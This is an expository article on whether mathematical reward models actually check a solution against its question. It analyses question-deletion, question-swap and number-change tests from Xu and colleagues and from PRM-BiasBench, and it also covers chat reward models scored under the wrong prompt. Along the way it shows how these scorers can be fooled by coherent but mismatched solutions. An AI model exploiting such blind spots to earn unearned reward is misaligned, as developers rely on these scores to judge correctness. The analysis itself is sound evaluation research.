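# Reward models that judge a solution's coherence without checking it against the question

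## What a reasoning reward model scores, and what the score should depend on

A reward model is a trained network that scores text from a language model. In mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, the text is a worked solution to a question, and the score should express how likely the solution is to be correct. Developers want such a score because a language model will write different solutions when given the same question many times, some right and some wrong, and checking them by hand is slow.

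If the right answer is already on file, a short program can compare it with the solution's final answer, and no reward model is needed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such programs work only on problems with an accessible reference answer, and that many of them evaluate only the outcome, not the steps. A reward model can score solutions to new questions that have no answer key.

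The same survey groups the uses of reward models by when they occur. After a language model is trained, developers can sample N solutions to one question and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). Earlier, while preparing training data, they can discard low-scoring solutions. During reinforcement learning, which makes a language model more likely to write whatever earns a high reward, the score can be the reward. In each case developers rely on the score instead of checking the solution, so it matters a good deal what the score depends on.

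We write $x$ for the question and $y$ for the solution, which consists of steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The last step usually contains the final answer.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether each training solution's final answer is right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In that design, the network outputs a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the solution, but every token has the same label, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The labels therefore don't record reasoning mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer.

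A process reward model (PRM) is trained on a label for each step of a solution and scores each step separately. The scores are meant to show whether a solution goes wrong and where.

Both kinds are supposed to output a probability of being correct. The reward models behind ordinary chatbots instead score relative preference, because they learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the source of much of the evidence on missing and altered questions, covers only reward models that score correctness, because correctness is well defined and is what people usually use to select reasoning.

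### The step classifier

Most of the PRMs in these tests are step classifiers, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls discriminative PRMs and treats as the oldest type. (The main alternative, a generative reward model, writes out a critique in words before it arrives at a score.)

Developers build a reasoning reward model from an ordinary language model. They remove the language-modelling head, the final component that turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and replace it with a small scoring head. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two linear layers as the scoring head on a Qwen mathematics model from Alibaba. The rest of the network keeps what it learned about language and mathematics, and further training adjusts it to scoring.

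The input is a single text containing the question followed by the solution's steps, with a special marker after each step. At each marker, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1. According to Qwen's model card, this number in the released Qwen model is the probability that the marker belongs to the "positive" class.

These networks process text from left to right. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that the network computes the score at step $t$ from only the question and the steps up to $t$. A PRM can therefore score a half-finished solution during a search. The question comes first, so the network can use it for every score, but whether a score varies with the question depends on what the network learned.

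### The target and the loss

Xu and colleagues write the score that a perfect reward model would give as

$$r_*(x, y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula stands for the probability that solution $y$ is correct, given question $x$. For a finished solution to a definite problem, the true value is either 1 or 0, and scores in between reflect the network's uncertainty.

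For a partial solution they write

$$r_*(x, y_{1:k}) = P(y_{1:k} \text{ is correct} \mid x),$$

where $y_{1:k}$ means the first $k$ steps.

Nobody can compute $r_*$ for a new question without solving it, so developers train a network $r_\theta$ to approximate it. The subscript $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training set consists of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is 1 if solution $y_i$ is correct for question $x_i$ and 0 if it is not. Write $p_i$ for the score $r_\theta(x_i, y_i)$ that the network gives to example $i$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the binary cross-entropy loss small:

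$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i:\, z_i = 1} \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\, z_i = 0} \log(1 - p_i).$$

The first sum is over the correct solutions and the second is over the wrong ones. A correct solution adds $-\log p_i$ to the loss, which with natural logarithms is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1. These two values are swapped for a wrong solution, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily in both cases. For a PRM, the sums are over the labelled steps as well as the solutions.

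Over a large set of examples, the loss is lowest when the score for each kind of input equals the fraction of those inputs that are correct. A network that fully used both $x$ and $y$ would therefore arrive at $r_*$. But the loss has no separate term that rewards using $x$, so using the question lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps predict the label.

### What a step score means

The formula for partial solutions is ambiguous because "correct" has a clear enough meaning for a finished solution but not for its first three steps. There are two common definitions for partial solutions, and they lead to different PRMs.

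A success-probability PRM estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, given the question and the steps so far. Developers usually get the labels by having a language model finish the partial solution several times and counting successes, so the probability also depends on which model does the finishing. Zhang and colleagues regard this as closer to predicting the final outcome, as a value model does in reinforcement learning, than to judging the step itself. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of success.

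A first-error PRM estimates whether each step is right. Its training labels end at the first wrong step because it is hard to say what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake (*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, 2025). In use, the first step that scores below a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as the location of the error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the task the same way and adds a position after the last step to stand for "no error".

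To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and the right way to combine them depends on which kind of process reward model (PRM) produced them.

Suppose a success-probability PRM gives a three-step solution the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95. The last score is the natural summary because it is based on the whole solution, including the answer, with no later steps left to forecast. The minimum, 0.5, would penalize the solution for uncertainty that later steps resolved. The product, about 0.29, would be worse because the three scores are successive estimates of the same probability, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times.

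Suppose a first-error PRM scores three steps 0.98, 0.12 and 0.9. The last score is misleading because the third step may follow from the second, but the second is probably wrong, and one wrong step is enough to spoil the solution. The minimum, 0.12, reflects this. Multiplying the scores is also defensible, and Zhang and colleagues do so for their own Qwen model, but the product shrinks as solutions get longer. For example, twenty steps scored 0.97 each have a product of about 0.54.

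Zhang and colleagues compared the last score, the minimum and the product in best-of-N selection. The last score picked better solutions for PRMs with success-probability labels, while the minimum and the product did better than the last score for PRMs labeled by human annotators or by a language model acting as judge. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) follows the same logic in testing two openly available PRMs. It uses the last score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates success probability, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which locates the first error. It also warns that the two models' resulting numbers are not directly comparable.

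The summaries can differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that for several PRMs, including the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum and the last score are the same. The share was much lower for the Qwen models.

### An example: Jeff's walk to work

In one easy question, Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? The solution has two steps: 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day, and 6 × 5 = 30 miles a week. This answer is right, so a good reward model should give the solution a score near 1.

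Xu and colleagues alter the question in three ways while leaving the solution alone. Applied to Jeff, the inputs look like this.

| Test | Question in the input | Solution in the input | Right answer | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back 5 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | 3 + 3 = 6; 6 × 5 = 30; answer 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Question deletion | (empty) | the same | none | undefined |
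| Question swap | How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have? | the same | 9 | 0 |
| Number change | Jeff works 8 miles away and walks there and back 7 times a week. How many miles does he walk in a week? | the same | 112 | 0 |

The clearest case is a solution paired with the wrong question. A calculation about a weekly walk doesn't answer a question about divisors, so its score should fall substantially when the questions are swapped. Tiwari and colleagues include this among their criteria for a robust PRM. The criterion applies to solutions that originally scored high, since a wrong solution that already scored near 0 should stay there after a swap.

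Changing the numbers in the question has a subtler effect. Jeff now walks 8 + 8 = 16 miles a day and 16 × 7 = 112 miles a week, so the solution's answer of 30 is wrong. The solution is as coherent as before, since its arithmetic is right (3 + 3 = 6 and 6 × 5 = 30) and its second step uses the result of the first. You can find the error only by comparing the solution's numbers with those in the question.

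An ideal first-error PRM would give a low score at the first step, since 3 is not the distance to Jeff's work. An ideal success-probability PRM might still assign some chance of success at that step, because whoever continues the solution could notice the mistake and start again. By the last step, the answer 30 is fixed and the score should be 0. Both summaries give the same result here.

The ideal scores for different types of reward model do not always agree. If Jeff's work is 5 miles away and he walks there and back 3 times a week, the right answer is (5 + 5) × 3 = 30, the same as before. The old solution still reaches the right answer, but its steps misdescribe the new problem. An ORM, or a success-probability PRM at the last step, should still give it a score near 1, but a first-error PRM should not. Random changes to the numbers will rarely produce this coincidence, but it shows that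 the claim "the ideal score falls" depends on the answer having changed or the steps having their own labels.

Deleting the question is different because the target, the probability that $y$ is correct given $x$, is undefined without $x$. The text "3 + 3 = 6; 6 × 5 = 30; answer 30" is right for one question about Jeff and wrong for another, so without a question it is neither right nor wrong. Given a collection of solutions to various questions, we could still calculate what share of the solutions with exactly this text are correct. That share may well be high for tidy arithmetic, but it depends on the collection, and the definition of $r_*$ doesn't require a reward model to output it. A reward model that behaves perfectly whenever a question is present could therefore give a score that stays near 1, falls to the average for all solutions, or drops to 0 when the question is deleted.

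### A missing question and a wrong question

Two different claims about a reward model can both be summarized as "the model ignores the question". The first is that its score barely changes when the question is missing: $r_\theta(\text{None}, y) \approx r_\theta(x, y)$, where "None" is Xu and colleagues' notation for an empty question. The second is that its score barely changes when the question is replaced with $x'$, a different question with a different answer: $r_\theta(x', y) \approx r_\theta(x, y)$. Only the second describes a mistake by the standard of $r_*$, at least for solutions that answered $x$ correctly and scored high.

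Deleting the question doesn't reveal whether a scorer checks solutions against it. One scorer could compare the solution with the question whenever there is one, and otherwise score it against the question it most plausibly came from. It would keep the score of Jeff's solution near 1 when the question is deleted, and drop it to 0 when the question is changed to 8 miles and 7 trips. This scorer works as it should. Another scorer could compute its score from the solution alone. Its score would also stay near 1 when the question is deleted, but it would stay there after the change to 8 miles and 7 trips too, even though the solution's answer is 30 and the correct answer is now 112.

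A reward model's score could also change a lot when the question is deleted, yet be the same for every question supplied. If the model was always given a question before the solution during training, it may behave oddly without one merely because the input is unfamiliar.

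## What happens to the score when the question is deleted

In February 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research reported that removing the question generally changed a reward model's scores less than keeping the question and removing part of the solution.

### Models, questions and settings

The solvers, the language models that write the solutions, belong to the Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3 families. Two of the four reward models are Skywork-o1-Open-PRM models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen 2.5. The other two, an ORM and a PRM, come from the open-source project RLHFlow and are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Judging by their names, these two were trained on DeepSeek data.

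The questions come from five collections. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems. GaoKao-2023-En has questions in English from China's university entrance exam, and Minerva Math has university-level problems.

In the tests of how far scores move, the solver wrote 32 solutions to each question at temperature 0.8. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. At 0, a solver always picks the most likely token and would write nearly the same solution every time, while at 0.8 its solutions can differ. The PRM's score at the last step served as the score for the whole solution, which suits the Skywork models because they estimate the chance of success.

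Not every test used every model or collection.

| What Xu and colleagues measured | Solver | Reward models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Skywork 1.5B | GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En |
| Change in the ranking of solutions | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | MATH500, OlympiadBench |
| Accuracy of best-of-N selection | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B and 7B | GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math |
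| Accuracy of best-of-N selection | Llama 3.2 1B | RLHFlow ORM and PRM | GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math |

So all the direct evidence on how far scores move comes from one small reward model scoring one small solver's work.

Xu and colleagues posted the preprint on 20 February 2025, and a year later that was still its only version. The website of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper with an identical abstract but names no track or workshop, so the entry doesn't show what kind of review the paper passed. Nothing in either record suggests that the results changed after February 2025.

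### The absolute difference

Let $r$ be the score of a solution with its question, and $r'$ the score after an alteration. Xu and colleagues compute

$$d = |r - r'|.$$

(They write $r^*$ for the altered score, which is easy to confuse with the ideal score $r_*$.) Because both scores lie between 0 and 1, so does $d$. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 both give $d = 0.3$.

Each solution gives one value of $d$ for each alteration, so MATH500 alone gives 500 × 32 = 16,000 values per alteration. The paper shows them as density plots, one for each collection of questions. A curve concentrated near 0 means the alteration hardly changed most of the scores, and a curve that stretches to the right means it changed many of them a lot.

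The paper calls $d$ the "absolute error", which is slightly misleading because $d$ measures the distance from the original score, and that score may itself be wrong. If the reward model gave a wrong solution 0.9 and the alteration brought it down to 0.1, the new score would be more accurate, but $d$ would be 0.8.

### Deleting the question and deleting the steps

For comparison, Xu and colleagues also kept the question and cut the solution in three ways. They removed the first half of the steps, the last half, or all of them, leaving only the box with the final answer. The table applies these cuts to the solution of a problem about Jeff's walk to work (3 miles each way, there and back 5 times a week). The ideal score follows the paper's definition, the probability that the solution produces a correct outcome.

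| Alteration | Input to the reward model | Ideal score | Change in the actual scores, across the four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | question; 3 + 3 = 6; 6 × 5 = 30; answer 30 | 1 | (reference) |
| Question deletion | 3 + 3 = 6; 6 × 5 = 30; answer 30 | undefined | generally smallest |
| First half removed | question; 6 × 5 = 30; answer 30 | 1 | generally larger than for deletion |
| Last half removed | question; 3 + 3 = 6 | chance of finishing correctly | often larger than for the first half |
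| All steps removed | question; answer 30 | 1 | largest, especially on MATH500 and OlympiadBench |

The last column is in words because Xu and colleagues describe the plots without giving averages or medians. The ordering is clear enough from their description, but not the size of the gaps.

Removing the last half is the easiest result to explain, and it says the least about coherence. Because a PRM reads from left to right, cutting off everything after the middle step doesn't change its score at that step. The measured difference is therefore

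$$d = |r_\theta(x, y_{1:n}) - r_\theta(x, y_{1:n/2})|,$$

which is just how far the PRM's estimate moved while it read the second half.

A good success-probability PRM should move during the second half. Suppose a perfect one gives a solution the score $m$ at the halfway point. With probability $m$ the solution ends in the right answer and the score rises to 1, a change of $1 - m$. With probability $1 - m$ it ends in a wrong answer and the score falls to 0, a change of $m$. The average absolute change is

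$$m(1-m) + (1-m)m = 2m(1-m),$$

or 0.42 when $m$ is 0.7. So a flawless PRM would also show large "errors" in this test whenever the outcome was still in doubt halfway through.

The other two cuts are different because they keep the final answer. Jeff's answer of 30 is right with or without the working, so by the paper's definition the ideal score stays at 1. But a step classifier has to produce its score without writing out any working. If the input contains only a question and an answer, the network must in effect solve the problem in a single pass to score the answer reliably. It may manage this for Jeff's walk but is much less likely to for an olympiad problem, which fits the finding that removing all the steps did the most damage on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

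A human marker would also be less sure of a bare answer than of a full solution, but that wouldn't show that the marker hadn't read the question. The steps are evidence of whether the answer is right, and a scorer with limited ability needs that evidence.

Comparing the effect of deleting the question with the effect of deleting the steps has a related problem, because worked solutions usually repeat much of the question. Jeff's solution contains the 3 miles and the 5 trips, so deleting the question loses little information, while deleting the steps loses calculations that appear nowhere else. A reward model that made full use of the question could therefore also lower its score less when the question is deleted than when the steps are.

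### How Xu and colleagues read the results

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters less than the steps in determining the score, and that the reward model can still judge a solution's quality without the problem. These claims are considerably stronger than the observation that the score moves less. In their discussion, they describe a consistency bias, in which a well-structured solution keeps its high score when the question is deleted, but scores become unstable when steps are missing. They take this as a sign that reward models rely on learned patterns of reasoning.

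The abstract concludes that reward models mainly assess coherence, not "true reasoning quality", and that the role of "explicit problem comprehension" in their scores is overstated. It adds that current reward models may be better at ranking responses than at verifying that they are logically valid.

Xu and colleagues say the field needs "causality-aware" reward models. They never define causality formally, but in context the word refers to the relationship between a question and its solution. Their suggestions include training on counterfactual tasks, rewarding solutions in which every step contributes, using human preferences to penalize superficial pattern matching, and having reward models express uncertainty. They studied existing models and didn't test any of these suggestions.

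The conclusion about coherence goes further than the deletion and truncation results support. To show that a reward model responds to coherence, you would vary coherence while holding other things fixed, for instance by comparing complete solutions that contradict themselves with complete solutions that don't. Truncation also removes information. In the most damaging condition, the input is one question followed by one answer, which lacks working but isn't incoherent. The body of the paper mentions "solution completeness" alongside coherence, and completeness better describes what the truncations varied.

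### What the measure hides

Because $d$ has no sign, the plots put a rise and a fall of the same size in the same place on the horizontal axis, even though the two would mean different things. If deleting the question mostly lowered the scores of right solutions, the reward model would have been using the question to recognize them. If deletion mostly raised the scores of wrong solutions, the model would have been using the question to catch mistakes.

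They also pool right and wrong solutions, which can hide the failure that a user of the reward model would worry about. In a hypothetical example with ten solutions, eight right and two wrong, two scorers both give right solutions 0.95 and wrong ones 0.30 when the question is present.

- Without the question, scorer A gives all ten solutions 0.95. The eight right ones don't move and the two wrong ones rise by 0.65, so the average $d$ is 0.13. Scorer A can no longer tell right from wrong.
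- Without the question, scorer B lowers every score by 0.20. Its average $d$ is 0.20, but the right solutions (0.75) are still far above the wrong ones (0.10).

By this measure, scorer A looks less dependent on the question than scorer B, even though A depended on it completely for the only thing that mattered. A full density plot shows more than an average, and a careful reader might notice a small bump near 0.65 for scorer A, but couldn't tell whether the solutions in that bump were right or wrong.

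How serious this is depends on how often the solver is right. Xu and colleagues give no accuracy for the 1.5B solver whose solutions appear in the plots, but they report that the 7B version solves 95.7% of GSM8K, 83.2% of MATH500 and 41.2% of OlympiadBench in a single attempt. The smaller solver is presumably weaker, but probably still right more often than not on GSM8K and MATH500. Most of its solutions there would then already be correct, tidy and high-scoring, and deleting the question should lower their scores only a little. Almost any scorer that can recognize decent mathematics should show similarly small changes on these two collections.

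OlympiadBench is more informative because the 1.5B solver probably gets most of it wrong. If the reward model needed the question to catch those mistakes, deleting the question should have raised many scores and spread the curve to the right. Xu and colleagues describe the changes from deletion as generally low across the collections, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale, although they also say the distributions vary between collections.

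Even then, a wrong solution's score could stay the same for two reasons. It could be low both times because the mistake is visible in the steps themselves, as with a slip in algebra, or high both times because the reward model misses the mistake with or without the question. Only the first is good marking, but both give a $d$ near 0. Separate plots for right and wrong solutions would distinguish the two cases. These shouldn't have been hard to make, since the paper's accuracy figures already depend on knowing which answers are right.

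Large changes in confidence also look tiny when scores are close to 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a $d$ of only 0.009, but the implied odds that the solution is right drop from 999:1 to 99:1. If several solutions to the same question score above 0.99, a change of this size can alter which one ranks first.

### Which claims depend on these plots

Xu and colleagues state in the abstract, and repeat in the concluding discussion, that removing the question has "minimal impact on reward scores." This statement rests on the plots alone. When they describe the plots, they claim only that deletion generally gives a lower absolute error than the other alterations. Deletion could change scores less than removing half the solution does and still change them quite a bit, so calling the impact "minimal" requires a number for its size, which the paper's text doesn't give.

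The abstract's claim about changed numbers also rests only on plots of this kind, with the same reward model and solver. In those plots, changing numbers and swapping the question each moved the scores more than deleting the question did, which counts against the idea that the reward model doesn't use the question at all.

The evidence on missing steps is somewhat broader. Xu and colleagues also tried removing the first and last halves of solutions in their best-of-N tests with all four reward models. They didn't do the same with leaving only the final answer, the change that affected scores most.

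The abstract also says that the findings hold across "multiple architectures, datasets, and tasks". For the change in scores, this is true only of the four datasets. Xu and colleagues measured that change in a single 1.5-billion-parameter network and tested the other three reward models only on selecting solutions. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so those tests can't show that the other models' scores also remained stable. A model could lower every score by the same amount when the question is deleted and still select the same solutions.

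## What happens when the question is swapped or its numbers are changed

The 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model scores the same solution differently under different questions, so it does not ignore the question altogether. Xu and colleagues scored solutions under wrong questions, using the same solver and the same measure $d$ as in their deletion test. On all four collections, the scores moved further than when they deleted the question.

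The questions were swapped by shuffling questions and solutions, and the numbers were changed by putting random values into the original question. Swapping the question changed the scores moderately, while changing its numbers affected them most. Both effects were strongest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

Changing the question's numbers should have a large effect on a good reward model's output, yet the paper's abstract presents this effect as evidence that reward models put "structural consistency" ahead of "causal correctness". Once Jeff's distance and number of trips change, the solution's answer of 30 miles is wrong, and the network can only detect this by comparing the solution's numbers with the question's. Checking a solution against its question requires this comparison, though it also requires more.

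Xu and colleagues also write that swapping the question "weakens the model's ability to assign consistent rewards". Consistency in that sense would be a fault, because the model would give Jeff's solution a high score whatever the question was.

The effect may be stronger on GSM8K because the solver is probably right far more often there than on OlympiadBench, so more of its solutions start with high scores that have room to fall. It may also matter that the numbers in a grade-school problem are usually quantities that the first step copies, while a number in an olympiad problem may be an exponent or part of a definition that the solution never repeats. The stronger effect therefore doesn't show that the reward model compares numbers more carefully on easy problems.

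Because $d$ has no sign, these plots can't confirm that the scores fell. A study from March 2026 kept the sign.

### PRM-BiasBench

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They started from ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions in which people have marked the errors, and used the language model GPT-4o to produce eight types of altered examples. They had introduced the resulting benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, in an earlier version of the study in 2025.

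For each pair they computed

$$\Delta R = R(\text{altered}) - R(\text{original}),$$

so a negative value means that the alteration lowered the score. $R$ is the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork.

Four of the alterations change only the wording of the solution and should not change the score. One inserts a false assumption into the solution, and the other three change or delete the question. The table gives the mean of $\Delta R$, with the standard deviation in brackets.

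| Alteration | What changes | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | different words, same mathematics | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | a step explains itself at length | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | a step becomes terse | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | the result comes before the reason | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question deletion | no question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
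| Question swap | Jeff's solution follows a question about a red rope | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Number change | Jeff's 3 miles and 5 trips become 8 miles and 7 trips | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption | a step adds "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

The deletion row gives the size of the effect, which Xu and colleagues' text does not. A signed mean can be small because rises and falls cancel, but the standard deviation $s$ limits how much they can cancel. The average absolute change lies between the absolute value of the mean and $\sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + s^2}$. For deletion, that is between 0.07 and 0.17 for Qwen and between 0.20 and 0.32 for Skywork. "Minimal" fairly describes the lower end of Qwen's range, but not the change for Skywork, whose average score fell by a fifth of the scale.

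Changing the numbers in the question lowers the scores from Qwen's PRM by a large and fairly uniform amount. The mean change is −0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so no more than about 13% of the solutions can have kept their score to within 0.2. This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. Qwen's PRM therefore does compare the numbers in a solution with the numbers in the question.

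The number-change results are hard to reconcile with Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution's wording, and therefore its fluency, unchanged. A scorer that responded only to fluency would give $\Delta R = 0$, but Qwen's average was −0.85. Tiwari and colleagues also base their conclusion on what happened when they used PRM scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

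The drops in the false-assumption row aren't directly comparable because the two PRMs estimate different things. Tiwari and colleagues expect a robust PRM to lower its score substantially in this test. That is right for Qwen's first-error PRM, since an unfounded assumption makes the step faulty. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In the paper's example, the new sentence interrupts the calculation of a remainder, and if the calculation then continues as before, the final answer is still correct. The ideal success probability would stay at 1, so for this kind of PRM, Skywork's small drop of 0.15 may be closer to correct than a drop of 0.78 like Qwen's. This reasoning doesn't apply to the number change, which makes the final answer wrong.

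The checking procedure may have shrunk the averages slightly. After an automatic check, the researchers inspected by hand only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5 and dropped those in which they found a confounding factor, so this second check could remove only large changes.

### Conflicting accounts of the swap

The table's swap row contradicts the paper's main text. According to the text, Skywork "reliably penalizes" solutions under the wrong question, and the histogram of its score changes has a peak near −0.8. Qwen, according to the same text, largely fails to detect the mismatch, and its scores stay high. But in the table, Qwen's scores fell more than Skywork's, by 0.32 compared with 0.20.

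Both accounts can be true for Qwen. A histogram can peak at 0 while a long tail of large drops pulls the mean down to −0.32, although "largely fails" would then be rather harsh.

Skywork is harder to explain. Many of its solutions may already have had low scores under their own questions. A solution that starts at 0.05 can lose at most 0.05, so many such solutions would make the mean drop smaller. For example, if a quarter of the solutions scored high and fell by 0.8 while the rest were already at 0, the mean change would be −0.20, as in the table.

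But the standard deviation would then be about 0.35, and the table gives 0.25. The same inequality as before, applied to a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, limits the share of solutions that can have fallen by 0.8 or more to

$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.15.$$

The 0.6 is the distance from −0.20 to −0.80. If at most 15% of solutions fell that far, "reliably" is the wrong word. It would still be wrong if the two models' results had been put in the wrong columns, because with Qwen's entries the maximum share is only about 35%.

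The number-change row also limits how much dilution was possible. Scores can't go below 0, so Qwen's mean fall of 0.85 requires its original scores to average at least 0.85. If Tiwari and colleagues used the same solutions for both tests, Qwen can have given very few of them low scores originally. Skywork's original scores need only average at least 0.45, so many of them could have been low. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs of each type or their original scores.

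The table also lists the same mean and standard deviation for Skywork under deletion and under the swap. This may be a coincidence, or a row may have been copied by mistake. If a row was miscopied, it is more likely the swap row, because the text contradicts it and because Xu and colleagues found that a swap changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deletion did.

The paper is also inconsistent about hallucinations, its term for inserted false assumptions. A caption in the appendix says that Qwen "misses hallucinations", but the table shows a mean score drop of 0.78 for them. The main text is closer to the table, describing a sharp spike at −1 and many scores that hardly moved.

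In the plain-language summary for their ICML 2026 poster, Tiwari and colleagues say that PRMs often miss deliberately corrupted reasoning, but that doesn't show which model misses a swapped question. They say their code and dataset are public, so rescoring the swapped pairs should settle this. Until someone does that, Skywork's swap result deserves little weight in either direction.

### Why a nearly matching question costs more than an unrelated one

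Jeff's solution is wrong for both altered questions, so an ideal reward model would give it 0 each time. A human marker would probably find the mismatch easier to spot with the question about the rope.

The measured scores go the other way. If Qwen's two rows cover the same solutions, its average score was at most 0.15 after the number change and at least 0.53 under an unrelated question. Xu and colleagues found the same order for the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. For the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the order depends on whether the table or the main text is right about the swap. The table lists falls of 0.45 for changed numbers and 0.20 for a swap, but the main text gives a typical fall of 0.8 after a swap, which would reverse the order. Qwen's order is the same either way, since the main text describes an even weaker response to swaps than the table does.

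Two of the three PRMs show the pattern clearly. One possible explanation is that they respond mainly to local contradictions, where a statement in the solution conflicts with a statement about the same thing elsewhere in the input. In the question with changed numbers, Jeff works 8 miles away, but in the first step of the solution he walks 3 miles to work, so the two statements conflict directly. The question about the rope doesn't mention Jeff or his walk to work, so no line of the solution conflicts with it, and a deleted question leaves nothing for the solution to conflict with. If this explanation is right, scores should fall a lot when the numbers are changed and only a little when the question is swapped or deleted.

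This explanation doesn't predict exactly 0 for a swap, because unrelated problems can still conflict by chance, as when two algebra questions both define $x$. The false assumption fits it less well. Qwen's large fall could be a response to a conflict with the question, but the paper's example looks more like a claim that the question doesn't support than one it contradicts.

Agrawal (2026) provides some indirect support, arguing in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that PRMs trained on noisy step labels with too many positives come to reward fluency and local plausibility. Every step of a solution remains locally plausible when the solution is placed under an unrelated question. However, Agrawal's argument is about plausible mistakes within solutions, not the relation between a solution and its question.

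A more mundane explanation is that the PRMs were trained on one kind of mismatch and not the other. Language models sometimes copy a number wrongly from the question, so ordinary training data should contain such steps labelled "wrong". It will hardly ever contain a complete, tidy solution to a different problem. A network could learn to handle the first case and respond inconsistently to the second, without relying on contradictions in general as a sign of error.

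Small edits to the question would help to separate these possibilities. Each edit below leaves Jeff's original solution alone.

| Edit to the question | Right answer | Should the score fall? | Prediction if the score depends on local contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jeff" becomes "Maria", with the same numbers | 30 | not for the answer | it falls, because the names conflict |
| "in a week" becomes "in two weeks" | 60 | yes | it hardly moves, because every stated fact still agrees |
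| 3 miles becomes 8 miles | 80 | yes | it falls a lot |

The second edit is the most useful because it changes what the question asks without changing any fact that the solution repeats. A PRM that kept its score near 1 would be failing to check whether the solution answers the question. None of the eight alterations in PRM-BiasBench or the swaps and random numbers of Xu and colleagues do this.

### Chat reward models under the wrong prompt

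Reward models for chatbots respond to unrelated prompts much more strongly. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six of them, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the validation part of HelpSteer2, a set of prompts and responses with human ratings. They scored every response under its own prompt and under four other prompts chosen at random. They also had a language model write three related prompts that asked for something else.

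The table gives the average fall in the score, in standard deviations of the scores under the original prompts. The last column shows how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four random ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

| Reward model | Random prompt | Related prompt | Own prompt beats four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
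| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |

(The two Skywork models here are chat reward models, not the PRMs from the other tests.)

If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a fall of three standard deviations would take an average response well below nearly all the responses paired with their own prompts. These numbers can't be compared with those for Qwen's and Skywork's PRMs, because PRM scores run from 0 to 1 and Tiwari and colleagues don't report the spread of the original scores.

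These models' scores also depend on the real prompt. Across prompts in the older HelpSteer set, the average score of a prompt's responses had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.58 with their average human rating. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same instruction, the correlation dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15.

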